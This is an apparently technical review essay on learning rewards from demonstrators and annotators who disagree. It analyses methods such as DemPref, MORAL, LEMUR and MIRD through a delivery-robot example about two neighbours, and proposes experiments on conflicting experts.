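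But a Q-network trained on these demonstrations probably wouldn't alternate. The large-margin loss pushes the value of right above that of left for Ana's demonstrations, and the value of left above that of right for Ben's. With equal numbers of each, the average loss is the same whenever the two values differ by at most 1. Small chance effects in training then determine which action has the higher value, and the policy takes that action nearly every time.

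Suppose the policy goes left, as Ben wants. About half of the automatic labels then mark Ana's route as better than Ben's, and none mark the reverse. The reward model learns to give the right-hand route a higher reward because the policy happened to imitate Ben. Ben can't correct this in the first 500 comparisons, because every clip shows the robot going left. Once the policy starts going right, he has to win about 500 comparisons between the routes to cancel the labels. The longest schedule then has 6,300 comparisons remaining, so he could do it if he were the only annotator.

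This too is derived from the training rules. The closest experimental evidence comes from Breakout, where the labels seem to have passed on one expert's limited style of play, but that expert didn't conflict with any other expert.

Joint training can keep producing the same contradiction. LEOPARD, the method of Brown and colleagues, ranks all positive demonstrations above all the policy's recorded behaviour. Suppose Ana and Ben give equally many demonstrations, and the policy has gone right n times and left m times. With β = 1 and no smoothness penalty, the demonstration part of the loss is lowest when

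$$r(\text{left}) - r(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{2}\log\frac{n(n+1)}{m(m+1)} \approx \log\frac{n}{m}$$

If the policy has gone right 90 times and left 10 times, the demonstrations push the reward for left about 2.2 points above the reward for right. The reward is always higher for the route the policy has used less, so an annotator who sides with one neighbour has to counteract this push throughout training. Brown and colleagues' experiments had no conflicting experts, so they don't show how LEOPARD would perform when experts conflict.

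### Routes that nobody gets to compare

Annotators can correct only the behaviour that appears in the clips they compare. If the policy goes left with probability q, a random pair of its clips shows both routes with probability 2q(1 − q). Out of 500 pairs, about 250 show both routes when the policy splits evenly, but only about 10 do when it goes left 99% of the time. Pretraining that settles on one expert's behaviour therefore removes most of the comparisons that would reveal the disagreement.

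It can also hide a solution that both experts would accept. If Ana and Ben always demonstrate their favourite routes, a policy that imitates them never takes the detour, even when it is open, so neither of them can choose it in a comparison. The Atari policy makes some moves at random, with the share falling from 10% to 1% early in training, but isolated random moves are unlikely to produce a whole detour.

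It is unclear how often this happens in practice. Peschl and colleagues suspect that a rival to their system failed to learn to avoid vases for a similar reason, since attempts that broke fewer vases would rarely have appeared in its comparisons. That system had no pretraining, so a lack of variety isn't specific to pretrained policies. In Montezuma's Revenge, demonstrations instead gave annotators more behavior worth comparing.

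An engineer could also show annotators one expert's demonstration next to another's. Ibarz and colleagues tried comparing pairs of demonstration clips and saw no change in performance, but both clips in each pair came from the same expert. Pairing clips from conflicting experts would show annotators the disagreement directly, but still wouldn't show them the detour.

### Learning one goal by unlearning another

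Unlike DemPref's belief, a reward network trained first on demonstrations and then only on comparisons can lose something that both the experts and the annotators wanted to keep.

This can happen even with two weights. Suppose pretraining gives each neighbour's window a weight of 1, and Ana then compares right with left. The right route scores 1 higher than the left on the first feature and 1 lower on the second. Every time she picks right, gradient descent raises her weight and lowers Ben's by the same amount, so their sum stays at 2. If she picks right 88% of the time, the best fit has a gap of 2, with weights of 2 and 0. If she picks it 95% of the time, the gap is 3 and the weights are 2.5 and −0.5.

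With those last weights, going under Ben's window scores 2.5 and the detour scores 2. The robot would disturb Ben even if the detour delayed nobody, although Ana never said she wanted this. Her comparisons showed only that she cared more about her own window than his, and training reduced the weight on disturbing him to fit them. A comparison between the detour and the route under Ben's window would reveal the mistake.

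For neural networks, the evidence is less direct. Peschl and colleagues suspect that forgetting explains why a system they compared with their own learned to save people but neglected a fire. But their simulated annotator considered the fire only when two attempts saved equally many people, so the system may have had few comparisons from which to learn about the fire.

### How persistent is a starting point?

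Two recent studies of language models measured how much of a model's starting point remains after training on comparisons. Neither used conflicting experts, but they show that the starting point can affect both the reward model and the policy.

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using identical comparisons and settings. They then scored every word in the models' vocabularies as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama reward model gave higher ranks to words about individual achievement, and the Gemma one to words about relationships.

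With about 77,000 comparisons, this gap narrowed early and then stayed roughly constant for the last two thirds of training. In runs with different amounts of data, reducing the gap substantially took about 100,000 comparisons. A third model family, Qwen, still differed from the other two after 100,000.

This is direct evidence that comparisons may not erase what a reward model starts with. But the starting models differed in everything they had learned from web text and later instruction training, which is far more data than a set of demonstrations. The comparisons also weren't chosen to settle whether achievement matters more than relationships, so the difference may have persisted partly because too few of them addressed it.

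In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) studied the policy instead. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with SFT and then on comparisons, and tracked the models' stances on 550 questions about topics such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting, neutral or opposed. For the smallest Llama model, SFT on real chatbot conversations raised the probability of a neutral stance on immigration by 38 percentage points, while SFT on a synthetic instruction dataset raised the probability of a supportive stance by 15 points.

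Training on standard comparisons afterwards changed the stances less. Bhatia and colleagues attribute the generally small changes to the data, in which the preferred and rejected answers usually took similar stances. Their description of the changes as minimal is too strong for some of their results. On climate change, the probability of support rose by 20 points with PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm used for InstructGPT, and by 27 points with SimPO, a relative of DPO.

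They therefore generated supporting and opposing answers to 9,453 prompts and trained models to prefer one side. On immigration, PPO still changed the small Llama model's probability of support by no more than 2 points in either direction. DPO raised it by 53 points when the comparisons favoured support, which the SFT model already leaned towards. When the comparisons favoured opposition, DPO moved the model towards it, but opposition didn't become its main stance.

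Even clear and consistent comparisons can therefore fail to reverse what the model learned in SFT. But PPO uses a reward learned from the comparisons, and weakening the penalty for moving away from the SFT model allowed larger changes. The result shows how this penalty can keep a policy close to the SFT model, which is a different problem from comparisons failing to correct a pretrained reward.

### When comparisons can repair the reward

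The calculation for Ana and Ben also shows when pretraining does no lasting harm. DemPref's belief never rules out either neighbour's weights, so enough consistent answers from one annotator will outweigh the demonstrations. In simulations by Palan and colleagues, comparisons made up for a very poor demonstration. But the comparisons have to be varied. If Ana chose between left and right a thousand times, her answers would establish which window matters more to her, but not whether she would mind sparing both.

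This repair settles the conflict in the annotator's favour. That is right if the annotator owns the robot and the experts were only showing what it could do. If both experts have a legitimate claim, a reward that perfectly matches one annotator still leaves out somebody's preferences. Training a single reward model on comparisons from annotators on both sides brings back the compromise or, with more than two options, the Borda ranking.

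Pretraining can also teach the robot what the experts have in common. Suppose a third feature is 1 when the robot stays off a flower bed, and all twenty demonstrations do so. The features then add up to (10, 10, 20), and DemPref's formula favours a weight on the flower bed twice as large as the weight on either window. Peschl and colleagues found something similar with their own method, which kept vases intact despite hostile comparisons because both experts had avoided breaking them.

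An engineer who lowers β_D to protect against conflict loses much of this benefit. At 0.02, all twenty demonstrations together provide about as much evidence about the flower bed as one comparison answer. Because β_D is a single coefficient, the engineer can't set it high for what the experts agree on and low for what they dispute.

The harm that demonstrations did in Enduro doesn't show that conflicting experts cause the same problem. The tester was a weak player, but presumably wanted a high score as much as the annotator did. An engineer could distinguish poor skill from conflicting goals by asking the experts to compare their own demonstrations with behavior the annotator considers better. Someone who had merely played badly would usually prefer the better play, whereas Ben would still choose the route that spares his window.

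### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have published a direct test of whether conflict between demonstrators makes pretraining harmful. Several recent studies come close but leave out an essential part:

- *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) has several simulated experts demonstrate from the same situation, but keeps only the demonstration that earns the most under one shared reward. This removes any conflict before training starts.
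- *LEMUR* (2026) describes teachers with conflicting preferences, and Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PrefMoE*, study annotators who disagree. Both methods learn their rewards from comparisons.
- *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) combines SFT with DPO on one value at a time, but deliberately keeps the SFT data neutral.

The simplest test would compare the same system with and without pretraining, on agreeing and on conflicting demonstrations. In the fountain example, the agreeing set could contain twenty demonstrations from people who want what Ana wants, and the conflicting set ten from her side and ten from Ben's. The experts should be equally skilled, so that poor demonstrations aren't mistaken for conflict. All four conditions would then receive the same comparisons, first from Ana's side only and then, in a separate series, equally from both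 sides.

The researchers would need to measure the final policy by each neighbour's own reward, because an average could hide a large loss to one of them, and repeat the measurement after different numbers of comparisons. If conflict only makes demonstrations less useful, pretraining should still reduce the number of comparisons needed, but by less than when the experts agree. If the failure is lasting, the pretrained system should still do worse than the one without pretraining after many comparisons from Ana alone.

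Conflicting demonstrations are also more varied than agreeing ones, and variety alone can cause trouble, as it did for the simulated car that mixed two ways of overtaking. A further control could use experts who don't mind which side the robot takes and demonstrate both equally often. If pretraining on their demonstrations harmed the robot's driving just as much, conflict wouldn't be the explanation.

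The experiment should also pretrain the policy and the reward separately. Ibarz and colleagues pretrained the policy, DemPref pretrains the reward, and Bǎtrı̂neanu's thesis did both at once, so results from one may not apply to another. To find the cause of any failure, the researchers could run the system without automatic labels, count how many pairs of clips show both routes, and test the finished reward on pairs that differ only in one neighbour's situation.

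All of this could be done in a small project. Peschl and colleagues already have a small grid world with two simulated experts, one who helps people and one who cleans. For language models, researchers could reuse Bhatia and colleagues' paired answers as demonstrations. They would run SFT on supporting answers for one model and on an even mixture of supporting and opposing answers for another, then train both on the same comparisons. Each reward model would have to start as a copy of its SFT model, since otherwise the experiment would again test only the policy.

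## What changes when each expert gets a separate reward?

Peschl and colleagues try to avoid fitting a single reward model to conflicting experts. Their method, Multi-Objective Reinforced Active Learning (MORAL), learns a separate reward from each expert's demonstrations, then uses comparisons only to decide how much weight each reward gets. Every demonstration must be labeled with the expert who gave it.

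### Rewards first, then weights

MORAL first runs adversarial IRL on each expert's demonstrations, which produces a reward f_i and a policy that imitates expert i. It then divides each reward by the absolute value of the total that the imitating policy earns under it, and the rewards stay fixed after that. If Ana's imitator earns 40 points per episode and Ben's earns 5, each earns 1 point per episode after this normalisation.

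In the second step, the policy trains on a weighted sum of the rewards, w · r. As in DemPref, the belief about the weights starts out uniform over vectors of length at most 1, but MORAL rules out negative weights. It then repeats a loop:

1. The policy trains for a while on the sum, using the average weights under the current belief.
2. During this training, MORAL samples pairs of the policy's trajectories and saves the pair whose comparison it is least able to predict.
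3. An annotator compares the saved pair.
4. MORAL updates the belief with the answer, as DemPref does, and calculates new average weights.

The rule for choosing pairs is volume removal. Bıyık and colleagues replaced it in DemPref because it can favour questions from which the system learns nothing.

Suppose the detour at the fountain is closed. After normalisation, the right-hand route earns 1 point under Ana's reward and 0 under Ben's, while the left-hand route earns 0 under Ana's and 1 under Ben's. The weights on the two rewards both start with an average of 0.42. If Ana picks the right-hand route in one comparison, the averages move to 0.47 for her reward and 0.38 for Ben's. After 25 such answers, they are roughly 0.9 and 0.1.

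This calculation doesn't use the number of demonstrations. Extra demonstrations from both neighbours strengthened the compromise in DemPref, but in MORAL they only make each expert's reward more accurate, so they don't make the balance harder to change.

Normalisation limits how much a single answer can change the estimated weights. If each route earned 100 points instead of 1, weights of 0.4 for Ana and 0.6 for Ben would give Ana's answer a probability of about one in 500 million. That one answer, even if mistaken, would practically rule out every weighting that clearly favours Ben.

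### A policy close to every expert

The policy in the second step maximises the average of

$$\sum_t \left[ w \cdot r(s_t,a_t) - \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t) \right]$$

where the second term rewards it for keeping its choices varied. Peschl and colleagues proved that if the weights are non-negative and add up to 1, and every reward comes from maximum-entropy IRL, the best policy is the one that minimises

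$$\sum_i w_i\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi(\tau) \,\|\, p_i(\tau))$$

Here p_i(τ) is the probability of the trajectory τ under the maximum-entropy model of expert i, and D_KL is the KL divergence from the policy's behaviour to that model.

The proof starts from the KL divergence, which is the average of log π(τ) − log p_i(τ) over the policy's own trajectories. Both logarithms contain the same terms for chance events in the environment, so these cancel. The rest of log p_i(τ) is expert i's reward for the trajectory minus a constant. The weighted sum of divergences is therefore a constant minus the quantity that the policy maximises.

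For a single choice between options, the best policy is a weighted geometric mean of the experts' probabilities:

$$\pi^*(x) \propto \prod_i p_i(x)^{w_i}$$

Pooling instead takes an ordinary average, so a different option can win. Suppose one expert usually chooses A, another usually chooses B, and both sometimes choose M.

| | A | B | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Second expert | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
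| Pooled demonstrations | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Separate rewards, equal weights | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.45 |

The geometric mean of 0.65 and 0.05 is 0.18, and M's is 0.30. Dividing by the three options' total of 0.66 gives M a probability of about 0.45. Combining separate rewards therefore makes M the most likely choice, although it is the least likely under pooling, because the geometric mean penalises an option that either expert nearly always avoids. M remains the most likely choice until one expert has about 70% of the weight.

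Separate rewards help the delivery robot in the same way when the detour is open. With equal weights, passing the fountain on either side scores −2 and the detour scores −1, so a robot that maximises the combined reward takes the detour, which the pooled reward ranked last.

But the shared option doesn't always win. If the experts choose M only 10% of the time and their favourites 85%, the geometric mean of their probabilities is 0.21 for each of A and B, about twice the figure for M. No pair of weights then makes M the most likely choice, because a coin toss between A and B gives each expert a higher average reward than M does. An engineer who wanted to spare both experts their worst outcome would need a different way of combining the rewards.

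The compromise also depends on what the demonstrations contain. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, warn that rewards learned from demonstrations may only separate the best behaviour from everything else. If Ana always demonstrates the right-hand route, her recordings don't show that she prefers the detour to the route under her window. Her separate reward could score both equally badly, and then the combined reward would have no basis for favouring the detour either.

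Peschl and colleagues' system doesn't exactly meet the theorem's conditions, because normalisation changes the scale of each reward and the weights needn't add up to 1. The system still trades off the experts' rewards against one another, but the learned weights aren't the weights on the divergences, and the policy may be more or less random than the theorem predicts.

### Saving people and fighting a fire

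Peschl and colleagues tested MORAL in two simulated grid worlds. In both, MORAL used a hand-written reward for a main task as well as the rewards it learned from demonstrations.

The first world, Emergency, is a six-by-six grid with six lost people and a fire extinguisher in one corner. The agent has 75 steps. The hand-written reward gives the agent 0.1 points for each step spent at the extinguisher and nothing for saving people. To supply the missing goal, the researchers trained a program to save as many people as possible, recorded 50 of its attempts and learned a reward from them.

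A simulated annotator then answered 25 questions. It always preferred the attempt that saved more people, and considered time at the extinguisher only to break ties. The agent saved 5.76 people on average and spent 40.1 steps fighting the fire. With 10 questions, the agent already prioritized saving people but spent less time on the fire. The comparison of different numbers of questions used three random seeds.

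A system that learned its reward only from comparisons saved 5.62 people and spent 12.3 steps on the fire after 1,000 answers. MORAL's agent saved about as many people and spent over three times as long on the fire, after only 25 answers.

However, Emergency has only one expert, whose goal conflicts with the hand-written reward. The result shows that MORAL can balance two known rewards by asking a few questions, but not how it handles experts who disagree.

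### Helping, cleaning and leaving the vases alone

In the second world, Delivery, the experts do disagree. On a 16-by-16 grid, the agent can deliver packages to 12 places, help 12 people and clean 12 dirty tiles. It has 50 steps, far too few to do everything. Eight vases stand in the way and break if the agent steps on them. The hand-written reward gives 1 point for each delivery. One simulated expert helps people and the other cleans, but both avoid the vases.

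MORAL learned a separate reward from each of the two experts, then used a simulated annotator's comparisons to balance these rewards with the delivery reward. The annotator had a target balance between delivering, helping and cleaning, and the researchers repeated the training with different targets. The resulting policies covered a range of trade-offs between the three tasks. The same learned rewards could therefore serve annotators with quite different priorities, without new demonstrations.

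In another test, a hostile annotator preferred attempts that broke more vases but couldn't make the agent break more of them. The annotator can only choose between the experts' goals, not create one that none of them had. If each expert's reward subtracts a point for breaking a vase, then any mixture of those rewards with non-negative weights also penalizes it, or at worst breaking a vase has no effect on the reward.

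This protection is incomplete when the hand-written reward is part of the mixture. An annotator could shift all the weight to that reward, which depends on deliveries and not on vases. The agent would then stop walking around vases, though it wouldn't try to break them.

The same property prevents annotators from correcting a mistake that the experts share. If both experts walked around a rug out of habit, and the owner didn't mind the robot crossing it, no weighting would remove the penalty for crossing. A reward network that keeps learning from comparisons could lose the penalty, whether or not the penalty was a mistake.

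Peschl and colleagues also tested noisy answers. With fixed rewards, a mistaken answer can only shift the balance between known goals. The Bradley-Terry update also allows for some mistakes, so later correct answers can outweigh an early wrong one. Noise is still a concern when the annotator answers only 25 questions, because each answer carries much more weight than it would among thousands.

### Did separating the rewards cause the gain?

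MORAL's main idea is to keep the experts' rewards separate, but the comparison with the rival system can't show that this caused the better results, because the rival had no demonstrations and no hand-written reward. In Emergency, the rival had to learn from preference comparisons that time at the extinguisher mattered, while MORAL had the exact reward for the fire before training began.

The numbers of questions aren't directly comparable either, because MORAL used its 25 answers to set two weights, while the rival method used its 1,000 to train a whole reward network. A fair account of the human effort would also include MORAL's 50 demonstrations.

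In Delivery, the rival received 5,000 comparisons, but the annotator answered them using a different rule from the one it used for MORAL. Even a large difference in the results could therefore come from the demonstrations, the hand-written reward or the annotator's rule.

A fairer baseline would learn one reward from both experts' pooled demonstrations and use comparisons to balance it with the same delivery reward. If MORAL still did better with the same number of comparisons, the separate rewards would probably be the reason. The calculation with A, B and M suggests that MORAL would do better, at least when both experts sometimes demonstrate an acceptable compromise. In Delivery, the pooled reward would fix the balance between helping and cleaning in advance, so an annotator who wanted only cleaning couldn't get it by changing the weights.

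It is uncertain how far the results extend beyond these experiments. The worlds were small grids, trained programs stood in for the experts, and a program answered the questions. Real experts make mistakes, and a separate reward for each expert would encode that expert's consistent bad habits as goals.

One annotator also decides the trade-off between the two neighbours' wishes. If Ana answers the questions, the robot will favour her, even if it has learned accurately what Ben wants. MORAL has no rule for weighing both neighbours' wishes fairly. Peschl and colleagues acknowledge that a technical method can't by itself decide which values a machine should follow.

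### When the learned rewards stop working

*LEMUR* rebuilt MORAL for harder simulated tasks, including a hopping robot and Half Cheetah. Each task had two simulated teachers with different priorities, such as running fast or saving energy. In the hopping task, MORAL's returns rose early, peaked midway through training, and then fell steadily.

*LEMUR* attributes the decline to the fixed rewards. As the policy improves, it reaches situations that the experts never demonstrated, where the learned rewards may be wrong. The same thing happened with the frozen reward models in the Atari experiments. Comparisons would normally correct such errors, but in MORAL they can only change the weights on those rewards.

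The learned weights also collapsed in Half Cheetah. MORAL did even worse there with its original training algorithm, so the researchers blame MORAL's method of estimating weights. Differences between reward scales could produce a similar effect, as in the example with 100 points per route, but the experiment doesn't identify the cause.

The rebuilt system's learned rewards depended only on the robot's state, not on its actions, which may also have handicapped it. A teacher who wants to save energy cares about how hard the robot pushes, but these rewards could reflect that effort only through its later effects on the robot's position and speed.

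*LEMUR* also describes a better-performing method of the same name, which learns from comparisons without demonstrations. Each teacher answers separate questions and has a separate reward model. The system keeps collecting answers, updating the models and recalculating the rewards of its stored experience. It trains six policies with different weights, instead of learning one set of weights, and lets each teacher pick a favourite.

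The scoring method gives this design an advantage over MORAL in the published results. For each teacher, the researchers recorded the best recent result from any of the six policies, so the two teachers' scores could come from different policies. MORAL had only one policy, which had to satisfy both teachers. A fairer comparison comes from Half Cheetah, where the researchers looked for the single attempt that served both teachers best, giving extra weight to the worse-off teacher. LEMUR scored 4,886, compared with 3,313 for a rival that also trained six policies but pooled the teachers' answers.

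Two simpler systems made almost no progress in any task. One pooled all the answers into a single reward model, and the other learned a separate reward for each teacher but trained one policy on their average. *LEMUR* presents this as evidence that combining conflicting rewards into one number is harmful. If so, the second system's failure would suggest a problem for MORAL, which also trains one policy on a weighted sum of rewards.

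The simpler systems may have failed because they lacked varied experience, which is a simpler explanation and probably a better one. In Half Cheetah, one teacher weighted the two underlying goals 0.6 and 0.4, and the other weighted them 0.4 and 0.6. Their average weights the goals equally, which is a reasonable aim, and LEMUR trains some of its six policies on very similar mixtures. But those policies also learn from one another's experience, which a single policy can't do, and LEMUR's performance dropped most when the researchers removed this sharing.

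LEMUR still performed well when the researchers made the teachers' priorities more different. In Half Cheetah, it achieved over 90% of the return of a version trained on the true rewards, even when one teacher's weights were 0.9 and 0.1 and the other's were the reverse. Two of the researchers also acted as teachers, each answering 200 questions in under half an hour. Their test shows that people can use the method, but both knew how it worked and were following written instructions to prefer different things.

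### One reward for each value

Another option is to learn a separate reward for each goal instead of each person. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) notes methods that ask people about each goal separately, such as whether a chatbot's answer is helpful and whether it is harmless. It also describes the opposite case, where the goals are already known and comparisons are needed only to learn how much weight a user gives each one. MORAL's second step works this way, except that its goals come from demonstrations.

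*Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) learns a list of rewards from a teacher's comparisons. According to *LEMUR*, it assumes that one consistent teacher gives all the answers. Its theorem states that if the learned reward matches the teacher's preferences perfectly, a policy that is best for that reward is also best for the teacher. The same reward can't match all the answers from teachers who disagree, so the guarantee wouldn't cover that case.

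Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues account for differences between people by separating what a value means from how much it matters. Everyone shares one reward for each value, but each group has its own weights for those rewards. Shah and colleagues describe a similar setting for IRL, in which experts share features but have private weights. In the fountain example, Ana and Ben would agree on which routes are slow and which are quiet for whom, and would differ only in how much they cared about speed and quiet.

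The system learns the rewards and weights from people who compare trajectories several times, once for each value and once for their overall preference. It repeatedly assigns each person to the group whose weights best predict that person's answers, then refits the rewards and weights. It also collects comparisons of the policy's new behaviour as training continues, so the rewards keep changing, whereas in MORAL they stay fixed.

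Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method on simulated people, with ten runs for each task. In a firefighting task, 15 people weighted professionalism and saving lives in five different ways. The learned groups predicted 96.8% of their overall preferences correctly, compared with 92.2% for an adapted version of the 2025 method. The gap was smaller in a driving task with 28 people and three values, at 90.8% compared with 89.0%.

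The method usually merged some people who wanted different things. In eight of the ten firefighting runs, it found four groups for five sets of weights. In the driving task, it found four to six groups for 14 sets. Having fewer groups makes the result easier to understand, but a person whose weights differ from the rest of their group gets a policy meant for somebody else. The method also needs people to agree closely on what each value means, which Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assume.

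*Adaptive Alignment* (Harland, Vamplew and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a system should learn many policies in advance and switch between them according to the user's reactions, such as facial expressions. The paper describes this framework but doesn't test it, and cites MORAL as an earlier step towards systems that adapt to people's values. Switching could work well for a chatbot that talks to one person at a time, but a delivery robot has no single user to adapt to, because its route affects both Ana and Ben.

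## How else can a learner cope with conflicting experts?

MORAL requires each demonstration to be labeled with the expert who gave it, learns one reward per expert, and lets a single annotator set the balance between the rewards. Other methods differ in whether their data must identify the experts, whether they learn one reward, several, or a distribution, and who decides the trade-off. Most of them learn only from comparisons or rankings.

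### Keeping contradictory rewards in play

Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, start from two already learned reward functions that contradict each other. In their example, Alice says she wants avocado toast, but her past choices suggest that she prefers cake. One system infers a reward from what she says, another infers a different reward from what she does, and each gives its own reward a high probability. At least one of them must rest on a bad assumption about Alice. Reward-rational choice multiplies the two systems' probabilities for each candidate reward. Here every product is very small, so normalising them is likely to give a meaningless distribution.

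Rohin Shah, one of the three researchers, had earlier suggested that the Atari system should follow the comparisons whenever they conflict with the demonstrations. This paper doesn't pick a winner. Its method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), builds a distribution over rewards by repeating these steps:

1. It draws a random number b between 0 and 1.
2. It simulates a set of trajectories. Each one comes from an agent pursuing the first reward with probability b, and otherwise from an agent pursuing the second.
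3. It fits a single reward to the whole set by maximum causal entropy IRL.

The third step is the same pooling that hid the conflict between Ana and Ben. But MIRD pools many times, with a different mixture each time, and keeps all the resulting rewards.

This can change what the delivery robot does. Suppose the detour is open, both neighbours choose noisily, and each simulated set is large. Every reward that MIRD fits then scores at least one side of the fountain above the detour, but which side depends on b. Krasheninnikov and colleagues drew b from a distribution that favours values near 0 and 1. Under that distribution, the detour scores −1.33 on average and each side −1.46, so a robot that maximises the average reward takes the detour. If every value of b were equally likely, each side would average −1.25 and the robot would go back to disturbing one of the neighbours. The engineer therefore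 sets the trade-off by choosing the distribution of b.

### Four requirements that pull against each other

Krasheninnikov and colleagues want the distribution to have four properties:

- **Corrupted weights:** if each source may have got some feature weights wrong, the distribution should include every reward that takes each weight from one source or the other.
- **Intermediate trade-offs:** it should include rewards that balance two features anywhere between the two sources.
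- **Informativeness:** where both sources lead to the same behaviour, the rewards in the distribution should too.
- **Balance:** the behaviours that the two sources favour should appear about equally often.

MIRD has the last two properties but not the first two. This matters in one of the paper's examples, where an assistant can book Alice one of four flights: $1 and nine hours, $2 and five hours, $6 and two hours, or $9 and one hour. One source implies that she wants the fastest flight and the other that she wants the cheapest. MIRD's simulated agents take only the $1 and $9 flights, so MIRD never learns a reward that favours the $2 flight, although that flight is the best if a dollar matters as much as an hour.

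A variant, MIRD-IF, also simulates agents whose rewards take some weights from one source and some from the other. Combining the first source's weight on cost with the second's weight on time gives an equal weighting, so this variant does consider the $2 flight. However, it satisfies only a weaker form of informativeness, because the new agents may do things that neither source favours.

MIRD also guarantees that an agent following any reward in its distribution earns at least as much true reward as it would from the worse of the two sources, provided its choices are as noisy as in the model. This is reassuring when Alice is the only person involved and has one true reward. For Ana, though, the worse source is Ben's reward, so a robot that always drives under her window would still satisfy the guarantee.

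### Stopping before an irreversible step

A broad distribution is most useful if the agent can wait for more information. Krasheninnikov and colleagues adapted an existing method that discourages actions which close off options. In situation s, the agent picks the action a with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_r\left[\max\big(Q_r(s,\text{wait}) - Q_r(s,a),\, 0\big)\right]$$

where Q_r is the total reward the agent could still earn under reward r, and λ sets how cautious it is. The second term is the average loss, over the rewards in the distribution, from acting now instead of waiting.

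MIRD and MIRD-IF were tested in a small simulated kitchen. The agent can turn flour into pasta or dough, and dough into cake or toast, and it can't undo any of these steps. In one test, the first reward gave 3 points for cake, the second gave 3 for toast, and both gave 1 for pasta. With MIRD, the agent made dough, which keeps cake and toast possible but rules out pasta. With MIRD-IF, it left the flour alone. Either choice could be right, depending on whether both sources might have overrated their favourite dish.

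In another test, one reward gave 1 point for toast and the other gave between 0.01 and 0.7 points for cake. An agent that added the two rewards always made toast. The larger reward overwhelmed the smaller one least often with MIRD and MIRD-IF. However, these agents sometimes did nothing because IRL had given dough a negative reward.

The researchers tested each result with only five random seeds, in a world whose rules the agent knew completely. They acknowledge that running IRL for every sample could take too much computation in realistic environments. They also didn't test the step that would settle a conflict, where the agent asks a person which reward is right.

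### What comparisons can reveal about hidden groups

MIRD receives its conflicting rewards already separated. If the data are mixed, unlabelled answers, the learner first has to find the groups, and pairwise comparisons may not contain enough information to identify them.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MoPLEx*, give an example with four answers. Half of the annotators rank them ABCD and the other half BADC. Everyone prefers A and B to C and D, but people split evenly over A against B and over C against D. If the two halves instead rank them ABDC and BACD, the annotators split the same way as before on every pair and every set of three. The only difference is whether the people who prefer A to B also prefer C to D, and the learner needs rankings of all four answers to find out.

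Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*, proved the general version. The Plackett-Luce model treats a ranking as repeated noisy choice: a person picks a favourite, then a favourite from what remains, and so on. With k groups and at most 2k − 1 options, different sets of groups can produce identical data, however many rankings the learner collects. With m options, where m is at least 6, complete rankings identify the groups in all but a vanishingly small set of cases if

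$$k \le \left\lfloor \frac{m-2}{2} \right\rfloor!$$

Rankings of six options are therefore enough for two groups, and rankings of eight for six groups.

Pairwise comparisons can still be useful despite these results. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues proved in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (2022) that a mixture of two Bradley-Terry groups is also identifiable in all but a vanishingly small set of cases. This takes at least five options, because there must be at least as many pairs as unknowns. Four options form six pairs, but the model has seven unknowns (three reward gaps for each group and the groups' relative size). Five options form ten pairs, and the model then has nine unknowns. The proof assumes unlimited data and people whose mistakes follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly.

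In practice, more than two groups are hard to separate using pairwise comparisons. When Li, Wang and colleagues trained a small language model on synthetic data, it sorted comparisons from three or four groups no better than chance. Longer rankings let it recover the groups. To lengthen real rankings without further human judgments, they generated extra answers with a base model and placed them below the ones that people had ranked. They report that this improved the sorting of annotators by 43.7% on average over simpler models. The added information comes from assuming that the extra answers are worse, and a trained ranking model agreed with that assumption for just over 81% of them.

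Annotators don't always have to rank every option. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (2019) proves that two groups are identifiable over four or more options if people name their top two in order and answer every pairwise comparison.

Forced choices also make an even split hard to interpret, because it could come from two groups with lasting, opposite preferences or from people who don't care. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines which of these explanations binary answers can support. An "equally good" button, like the one in the Atari system, would help with the extreme cases, because indifferent people would press it and Ana and Ben would not.

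### Learning several rewards from rankings

*Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (Myers, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) bases a robot-learning method on Zhao and colleagues' theorem. For each question, one person ranks six trajectories. The learner isn't told who answered, but it can use the fact that one person made all 15 pairwise judgements in the ranking. A ranking therefore gives the same kind of evidence as a demonstration that passes ten fountains.

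The learner assumes M groups, each with its own weighted sum of features, with group m supplying a share α_m of the answers. It updates its belief about all the weights and shares after every ranking and chooses the next question by information gain.

In simulations with 100 pairs of experts, a model with two rewards became more accurate over 15 rankings. A model with a single reward didn't improve, and its average error grew because it failed badly when the two experts were far apart.

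Myers and colleagues also ran two studies with people. In the first, 24 participants ranked attempts to fly a simulated spacecraft. Before each question, they received an instruction, hidden from the learner, either to land softly or to stay in the air as long as possible. In the second, 26 people worked in pairs to teach a Fetch robot where to put a banana. The shelf for fruit was full, the one for cooked meals had some space, and the one for toys had plenty. In this study, the disagreement came from the participants' own opinions about where the banana should go.

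With questions chosen by information gain, the learner reached the same final accuracy as with random questions, using about 35% fewer rankings in the first study and about 10% fewer in the second. Accuracy here means how well the learner predicted further rankings, and nobody tested whether the robot's behaviour satisfied both people. The method produces a reward for each group but doesn't determine which one the robot should follow. The engineer also has to choose M in advance, although Myers and colleagues suggest trying several values.

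### Several reward models that give one answer

PrefMoE, by Yuan and colleagues, also contains several reward models, but it outputs only their combined score. Four reward networks share a common base and score each clip. A fifth network, the router, weights each score based on the clip. A penalty keeps the router from putting all the weight on one network.

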